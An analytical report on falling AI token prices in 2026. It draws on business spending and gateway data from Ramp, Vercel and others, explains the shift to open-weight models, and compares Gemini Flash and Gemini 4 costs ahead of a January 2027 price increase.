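A price list doesn't show how much customers pay on average, because they can switch models or use the cache more. The AI index from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, uses transactions from more than 85,000 US businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Ramp's finding that the effective price, the average businesses pay per million tokens, fell 41% from its March peak of $1.15 to $0.68.

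Between 1 August and 9 September, before GPT-6 Sol or Opus 5.5 came out, the effective price fell 38% for OpenAI, to $0.48, and 22% for Anthropic, to $0.90. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributed the fall partly to price cuts and partly to customers moving to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage had dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and Kharazian was hearing of companies that set a cheaper model as the default for their staff.

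Google's discount can't have lowered Ramp's figure directly, because Ramp calculates it only from spending on OpenAI and Anthropic (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). At most, the discount could have lowered it indirectly by leading those two companies to cut their own prices.

By 22 October, Ramp's index was 48% below its peak, or about $0.63. Ramp now put the peak at $1.22 in late February, so it seems to have revised the series, and the October and early September figures aren't strictly comparable. If they are roughly comparable, the effective price had fallen only another 7% since early September, despite the large cuts in between. Customers may have needed time to switch, or the October figure may include few days after 22 September.

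Other indexes show similar falls from different starting points. A volume-weighted average published by Silicon Data, which tracks computing prices, peaked at $2.07 in late May and was below $1.00 in October, a fall of 54%. It was already falling in June, when the trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the decline to a split between frontier AI, which only a few technology companies could afford, and the everyday AI that everyone else used.

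Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that revenue per token fell about 60% at OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many models. OpenRouter takes a flat fee of about 5%, so its revenue per token moves with the average price its customers pay. From March to August, its volume of Chinese models grew sevenfold.

All of these averages overstate how much cheaper a given job has become, because agents change the mix of tokens. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that longer agent sessions lower the average price because so much of their text is cached. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, the fully cached 40-turn task costs an average of $0.13 per million tokens, and the 300-turn version costs $0.084. The average is 35% lower at the same rates, even though the longer task costs 28 times as much in total.

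Total spending is a better guide to companies' bills. Ramp found that it was flat in August and September while usage rose, which Kharazian said had never happened before. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending then rose 1.65% in October, to a new peak. A small group of buyers heavily influences these totals, since 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies. The median firm in that group spent $10,200 per employee in October, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall.

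### How much of the fall came from price cuts

Vercel's data can be used to separate price cuts from changes in what customers buy. Its gateway carries tens of trillions of tokens a month. Vercel calculates the average price by valuing every request at the published list price and dividing the total by the number of tokens, so private discounts don't affect the figure. The gateway's customers probably react to prices faster than the businesses in Ramp's data, because the gateway makes switching easy.

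The average price on the gateway rose almost 20% in May, held steady in June and fell 13.6% in July. Vercel calculated that the price would have been flat in July if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the fall came entirely from customers switching to cheaper models. For example, 85% of the tokens that OpenAI's models gained that month went to GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna came too late in July to affect the average much.

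In August the average price fell 23.2%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices by then, but the main cause again seems to have been users switching to open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that these models' share of tokens rose from 36% to 56% in a month. The table shows estimates of the average price of each kind of model, based on Vercel's data on shares of tokens and spending.

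| | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | 36% | 56% |
| Open-weight share of spending | 8.6% | 14% |
| Average price of all tokens (July = 100) | 100 | 77 |
| Average price of open-weight tokens | 24 | 19 |
| Average price of closed tokens | 143 | 150 |

If neither kind of model had changed in price, the move to open-weight models would have lowered the overall average price by about 24%, slightly more than the fall that Vercel measured. Tokens from closed models became a little more expensive on average. A likely reason is that the cheapest work on closed models moved first, leaving work that needed expensive ones.

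DeepSeek's price increase of 16 August doesn't seem to have slowed the move to open-weight models, which reached a record 62% of the gateway's tokens on 22 August. They were still so much cheaper than most closed models that a higher price made little difference. Vaughan-Nichols estimates that, over the month, a token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model.

List prices probably did matter in September, when Fable's cached rate fell by 75% and two new flagship-class models came out at much lower prices. Woolf cites Vercel's October report, which puts the price per token at 43.3% of its April level. Vercel's earlier monthly changes add up to a fall of only about 20% between April and August, so the price would have had to fall by roughly 45% in September. But Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months, and a revision could account for part of the difference.

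### Google's share after 13 August

The discount doesn't appear to have won back the traffic that Google lost in July. Kitson gives Vercel's August figures for Anthropic and for open-weight models but not for Google, so Google's share has to be estimated from the total for closed models. That total fell from 64% of tokens in July to 44% in August. Google's share could have grown from its July level of 10.7% only if its closed rivals together lost more than 20 percentage points.

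Spending shows much the same pattern. In August, Anthropic took 64% and open-weight models took 14%, leaving 22% for OpenAI, Google and everyone else, down from 26% in July. Vercel values tokens at list price, so halving the price of Flash would by itself have lowered Google's share of spending. That makes spending a weaker guide to how much customers used the model.

August is also a poor test because the discount began almost halfway through the month. By November, Databricks' gateway data showed no sign of a large gain among the enterprises that use it. Databricks charts OpenAI's and Anthropic's models individually but puts all of Gemini in an "other" category with Grok. Google could still have gained customers who buy directly from it, and neither gateway would show them.

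### Why prices fell

OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their models had become cheaper to run and that they were passing the savings on to customers. OpenAI credited its September prices to better caching and inference, the process of running a trained model. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5. It also raised customers' usage limits when it cut prices, which makes its explanation more believable. Higher limits require extra computing capacity, which a more efficient model would free up but giving up profit to win customers would not.

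Kharazian instead sees a price war, and told Nolan in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were driving down the price of AI and with it their own ability to profit. Customers' lack of loyalty makes this worse. Kharazian told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of business spending from one company to another within a month. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) adds that specialised models will also threaten the two companies' growth. One example is TypeSafe AI's Jev, which makes structured decisions for software and doesn't write text. Almost 13% of paying teams on Vercel's gateway used it within a day of its release.

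The third explanation, pressure from open-weight models, is strongest for small models like Luna. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out in September that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, so OpenAI was comparing its prices with theirs. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, attributes part of the fall in average prices to customers sending work to open models instead of frontier ones.

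Ramp's data seems to contradict this, but it counts businesses rather than tokens. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. On Vercel's gateway in June, open-weight models already handled 29% of the tokens, though only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used one. A few heavy users can account for most of the volume, and they are also the customers that OpenAI and Anthropic would least like to lose. Ramp may also miss some use by companies that get open-weight models through a cloud provider.

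Until the summer, open-weight models competed mainly for low-priced work. That changed with GLM 5.2 in June and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July. Vercel found that these were the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work from closed models, while costing more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek. This competition may be why the price cuts reached Sol and Opus within a few months.

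Long-run price data give the open-weight explanation less support. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that the median closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the median open-weight one, and that this gap hadn't measurably changed since 2023. If open-weight models were forcing closed ones to match their prices, the gap should have narrowed. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out narrowing, since its range runs from the gap shrinking by 23% a year to growing by 86% a year. The analysis also counts every model equally, so a cut to one very popular model hardly affects the result.

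These explanations can all be true at once. Lower costs let a company cut its prices, and competition gives it a reason to do so instead of keeping the savings. Three kinds of evidence would help show how much each explanation matters.

From June to September, OpenAI's input price fell by 90% for Luna and 60% for Sol, while the new flagship, Astra, came out at twice Sol's original price. Prices fell most where open-weight substitutes were best, as would be expected if those models were pushing prices down. Cutting Luna's price also put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk. In early September, Luna and Nano handled more than twice as many tokens on Vercel's gateway as Astra and Sol did, but brought in a ninth of the spending. Halving Sol's price put far more revenue at risk, and OpenAI is more likely to have done that in response to Anthropic or because its own costs had fallen.

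Whether a cut is permanent also helps show if it came from lower running costs. The August discount on Sol looks like a promotion, as Google's does, because it lasts three months and a saving in running costs wouldn't expire. The September prices had no end date and came with new models, which fits better with the companies' account that running costs fell.

The most useful evidence on why prices fell would be profit margins, which should hold steady if the cost of serving a token falls as fast as its price, but shrink if companies are sacrificing profit to gain market share. In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* put Anthropic's margin at about 40% for 2025, up from −94% in 2024, and predicted that AI companies would raise prices before going public. Anthropic instead cut prices before filing to go public on 26 October. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for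 Skeptics* takes a much higher figure from the filing. If the two margins measure the same thing, Anthropic was keeping far more of each dollar of revenue than the year before, which would be evidence against a ruinous price war.

Most of that improvement must have come before the September cuts, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and that its growth slowed in the third quarter. According to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, price cuts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth. Profit could still have stayed the same if costs fell by as much. The fourth quarter of 2026 will be the first full quarter at the new prices, and Anthropic's margin in that quarter should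 show whether the company passed on savings or gave up profit.

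## Google's later models and the price rise due on 1 January 2027

Gemini 3.7 Flash will very probably double in price on 1 January 2027, as Google announced in August. Google Cloud's price list still showed the increase on 30 November, and a similar discount on two of Google's larger models ended on schedule that day. Flash customers now have more Google models to choose from than they did in August. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the same token price as 3.7 Flash but costs about 45% more per task at high thinking. Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $1.50/$7.50, the price 3.7 Flash is due to reach, but its cached input costs half as much as 3.7 Flash's will, so Hydrogen should be cheaper for most agents unless it needs many more tokens.

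### Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, 20 days after 3.7 Flash, at the same $0.75/$3.75 price, with the same end date for that price. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says the model gets better results because it "works harder", taking extra reasoning steps on complex tasks, calling tools repeatedly and sometimes using more tokens.

Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.58 per task for the new model at high thinking, compared with $0.40 for 3.7 Flash. It calls this an increase of about 40%, although the rounded figures give 45%. Average output rose by 30%, to 48,000 tokens, but the extra 11,000 tokens cost only about four cents. The other 14 cents must come from spending on input, which rose by about half, from $0.26 to $0.40 per task, because the new model took more turns in the agentic tests.

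In return, the index score rose from 56 to 59, with most of the gain coming from agentic work. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists a rise from 81.6% to 90.8% on Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, which means the new model failed half as often. It also lists a gain of one point on complex documents and a loss of 0.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

The upgrade is therefore good value only for some agents. If a failure costs $17 of a worker's time, the figure Rolfes used, 9.2 fewer failures per 100 tasks save about $1.56 per task, far more than the extra 18 cents. A business that mostly extracts information from documents would pay more for almost no improvement.

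Lower thinking levels reduce the cost. The table ranks both models' levels by score, with the January cost calculated by doubling the current one.

| Model and thinking level | Index score | Cost per task to 31 December 2026 | Cost per task from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 | $1.16 |
| 3.8 Flash, medium | 57 | $0.41 | $0.82 |
| 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
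| 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | $0.26 | $0.52 |
| 3.8 Flash, low | 52 | $0.24 | $0.48 |
| 3.7 Flash, low | 51 | $0.16 | $0.32 |

Each extra point costs more with either model. One model leads by a point at about $0.40, and the other leads by a point at about $0.25. So 3.8 Flash mostly adds a more expensive option at the top of the range, while 3.7 Flash still has the cheapest option.

Google's advice fits these numbers. In its launch post, Google advises developers who care most about efficiency to lower the thinking level or stay with 3.7 Flash, which "remains fully supported for efficiency-first workloads". Google Cloud similarly says in its guide that 3.8 Flash is more accurate but uses more tokens, and suggests 3.7 Flash to anyone optimising for compute.

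### Why another comparison gives 57%

Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Flash Costs 57% More to Run Than 3.7 Flash* (2026) compares what Artificial Analysis paid to run the whole index on each model, which was $1,077.95 for 3.8 Flash and $687.92 for 3.7 Flash. These are total costs rather than costs per task. They also come from version 4.2 of the index, which was introduced two days after the release, while the $0.58 figure comes from the previous version.

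The total adds up the cost of every question in every benchmark, so a benchmark with many questions influences it heavily. Cost per task avoids this because it is a weighted average. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 900 short questions and one with 100 long tasks. A new model raises the cost of a short question from $0.10 to $0.20 and the cost of a long task from $2.00 to $2.40. The total rises 45%, from $290 to $420, but the weighted cost per task rises only 24%, from $1.05 to $1.30.

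Something like this probably happened with 3.8 Flash. Total output rose 77%, from 79 million tokens to 140 million, while output per task rose only 30%. At $3.75 per million tokens, the extra output accounts for about $229 of the $390 increase in the total bill, but only four cents of the 18-cent increase in the cost per task. The total seems to give more weight to questions with short prompts and long reasoning. The change of version may also have contributed, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

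For a business running long agent tasks, the 45% increase is probably the better guide. A business that sends difficult questions with short prompts could see an increase well above 57%, because its bill is nearly all output. The benefit also looks smaller on version 4.2, where 3.8 Flash scored 47 and 3.7 Flash scored 45.

### Gemini 4 and the doubling on 1 December

Google announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. The prices below are from Google Cloud's list of 30 November, which covers all four.

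| Model | Announced (2026) | Input/output to 30 November | Input/output from 1 December | Cached input from 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 1 October | $2/$10 | $4/$20 | $0.20 |
| Carbon | 29 October | $2/$10 | $4/$20 | $0.20 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | $1.50/$7.50 | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.075 |
| Neon | 18 November | $3/$15 | $3/$15 | $0.15 |

Argon was the long-delayed flagship, and Carbon is a version of it tuned for longer reasoning. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) describes Hydrogen as the everyday model for coding and agents and places it below the other two. Hydrogen has effectively taken over Flash's role.

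Google announced the doubling in advance. In October, its *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* gave both prices and the date of the change. Google's announcement of 10 November also gave both prices for Carbon, according to EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026). Developers first got paid access to Carbon that day, so they had only three weeks at the lower price.

*Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the increase took effect on 1 December at every service tier. In Faisal's example, a team's bill for 10,000 calls a month with a large cached prompt rises from about $1,140 to $2,280. If the model's reasoning also doubles the output, the bill reaches about $3,880.

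At $2/$10, with cached input at $0.10, Google's flagship, Argon, cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. At $4/$20, with cached input at $0.20, Argon costs the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and twice as much as Sol, whose price hadn't risen.

Neon was already available, which may have made this easier. On 18 November, when Carbon still had its discount, Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. If Artificial Analysis used the discounted price, as it does for Flash, Neon now costs nearly 60% less per task than Carbon.

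### Whether the January increase will go ahead

The December doubling is the best available precedent, because Google set a similar discount with a fixed end date and ended it on schedule. It is only one case, and Flash customers probably care more about price than customers who want the strongest model. But Hydrogen gives Google another reason to end the Flash discount. If 3.7 and 3.8 Flash stayed at $0.75/$3.75, Hydrogen, the new everyday model, would cost twice as much per token as the models it is meant to succeed, and Google would probably have to cut Hydrogen's price too.

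The main precedent for an extension is Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price, which it announced 22 days before the planned increase. The equivalent date for Google is 10 December, so the lack of an extension so far is weak evidence that the price will rise. However, Sonnet 5 was then Anthropic's newest mid-range model, and the increase would have made it more expensive than its predecessor for the same text. Google has already released newer models than 3.7 Flash, and the January price only matches what 3.6 Flash cost in July.

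Competition is the best reason to expect Google to extend the discount. GPT-6 Luna already costs far less than Flash, and rivals have cut prices several times since Google set the January rate. Google could instead release a cheaper new model, as OpenAI did when it replaced its temporary discount on Sol. It is safer for a business to budget for $1.50/$7.50 than to count on a lower price.

Google doesn't appear to have announced any change to the schedule in the first days of December. The 30 November list still shows the prices of 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash doubling on 1 January. It describes the discount as a 50% credit on net spending, so Google Cloud customers may already be able to see the January cost on their bills before credits.

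Google also shows no sign of retiring 3.7 Flash soon. Digital Matters found no announced shutdown date as of 30 September, and the November price list includes rates for 2027. Artificial Analysis labels the model obsolete, but only because a newer Flash exists, and it still measures the model's speed on one standard workload. Even 3.6 Flash was still on Google Cloud's list on 30 November, 11 days after the end-of-support date Google Cloud had given in August. Either Google Cloud postponed that date or it had not updated the list.

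EconoTimes notes that Google didn't give an hour or time zone for the Carbon increase, and the Flash list gives only dates. Batch jobs can take up to 24 hours, so it would be safer to finish large year-end jobs by 30 December.

### Choices for a 3.7 Flash customer in January

The table gives the January cost of the earlier 40-turn bug-fixing task, assuming that each model uses the same number of tokens and that every reread hits the cache. The costs exclude cache-writing fees.

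| Option | Input/output (January 2027) | Cached input | 40-turn task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, standard tier | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.15 | $0.72 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, standard tier | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.075 | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, flex tier | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.075 | $0.36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, flex tier | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.0375 | $0.26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, standard tier | $0.30/$2.50 | $0.03 | $0.16 |
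| GPT-6 Luna (price of 22 September 2026) | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.01 | $0.05 |

TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) says that Hydrogen and Flash will cost the same per token from January, but this is true only of new input and output. Google discounts cached input by 95% for Hydrogen and 90% for Flash, which makes the 40-turn task 27% cheaper on Hydrogen. The 300-turn version would cost $11.08 on Hydrogen and $19.88 on Flash.

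Part of this advantage will disappear on 12 January, when Google starts charging $1.875 per million tokens for writing to the cache on Hydrogen. If this write rate replaces the normal input rate, as it does at OpenAI, the 40-turn task will cost $0.57. Hydrogen would then cost more than Flash if it used over about 27% more tokens. For single calls with nothing to reuse, Hydrogen has no price advantage, and it could cost more than Flash if Google charges the write rate on those prompts.

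Hydrogen also supports only automatic caching, so developers who store prompts in the cache themselves would lose the guaranteed saving. That loss matters more with a 95% discount, because a token that misses the cache costs 20 times as much as one that hits. If one in ten rereads misses the cache, the task costs $0.90 on Hydrogen and $1.08 on Flash, before write fees.

Artificial Analysis has made its index harder since August, so 3.7 Flash's score has fallen even though the model hasn't got worse. It scored 56 at launch and 45 on version 4.2, and Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Gemini 3.7 Flash (High)* gave it 39 in late October. Artificial Analysis says version 5.0 has nine tests, more than half of them agentic.

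Carbon's launch score of 59 is almost certainly from version 5.0, so Carbon is about 20 points above 3.7 Flash and not level with 3.8 Flash, which scored 59 in September. A fair comparison of Hydrogen with 3.7 Flash would also use version 5.0 for both, and would double Flash's cost per task if that cost still included the discount. Google claims that Hydrogen is 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash, but TrustList points out that only a team's own tests can show which model does the team's work in fewer tokens.

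Batch and flex requests to 3.7 Flash will cost $0.75/$3.75 in January, the same as standard requests now, so a customer whose work can wait could avoid the increase. However, the 40-turn task could take up to ten hours on flex. Hydrogen also has a tier at the same price, called Contributor, but it is an invitation-only preview and is unsuitable for confidential work because it lets Google use the customer's data to improve its products.

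A business could respond to the January price rise by using less thinking. One running 3.7 Flash at high thinking pays about $0.40 per task on the August index. In January it could switch to medium for $0.52, with a score three points lower, or to low for $0.32, with a score five points lower. A business already at medium, the default, can't get back to its current $0.26 by switching to low, which will cost 23% more.

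The smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite keeps its July price, but it scored 14 points below 3.6 Flash that month. It makes sense for labelling, translation and the simpler steps of an agent's work, but much less for long tasks, where its failures could cost more than it saves on tokens.

For buyers who care most about price, GPT-6 Luna is the first rival model to test. For difficult work, the larger GPT-6.1 Sol is more interesting, since it will cost about the same as Flash.

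Google Cloud charges 10% more for 3.7 Flash and Hydrogen when customers have to process data in a particular region. For these customers, the price of Flash will rise from $0.825/$4.125 to $1.65/$8.25 on 1 January.
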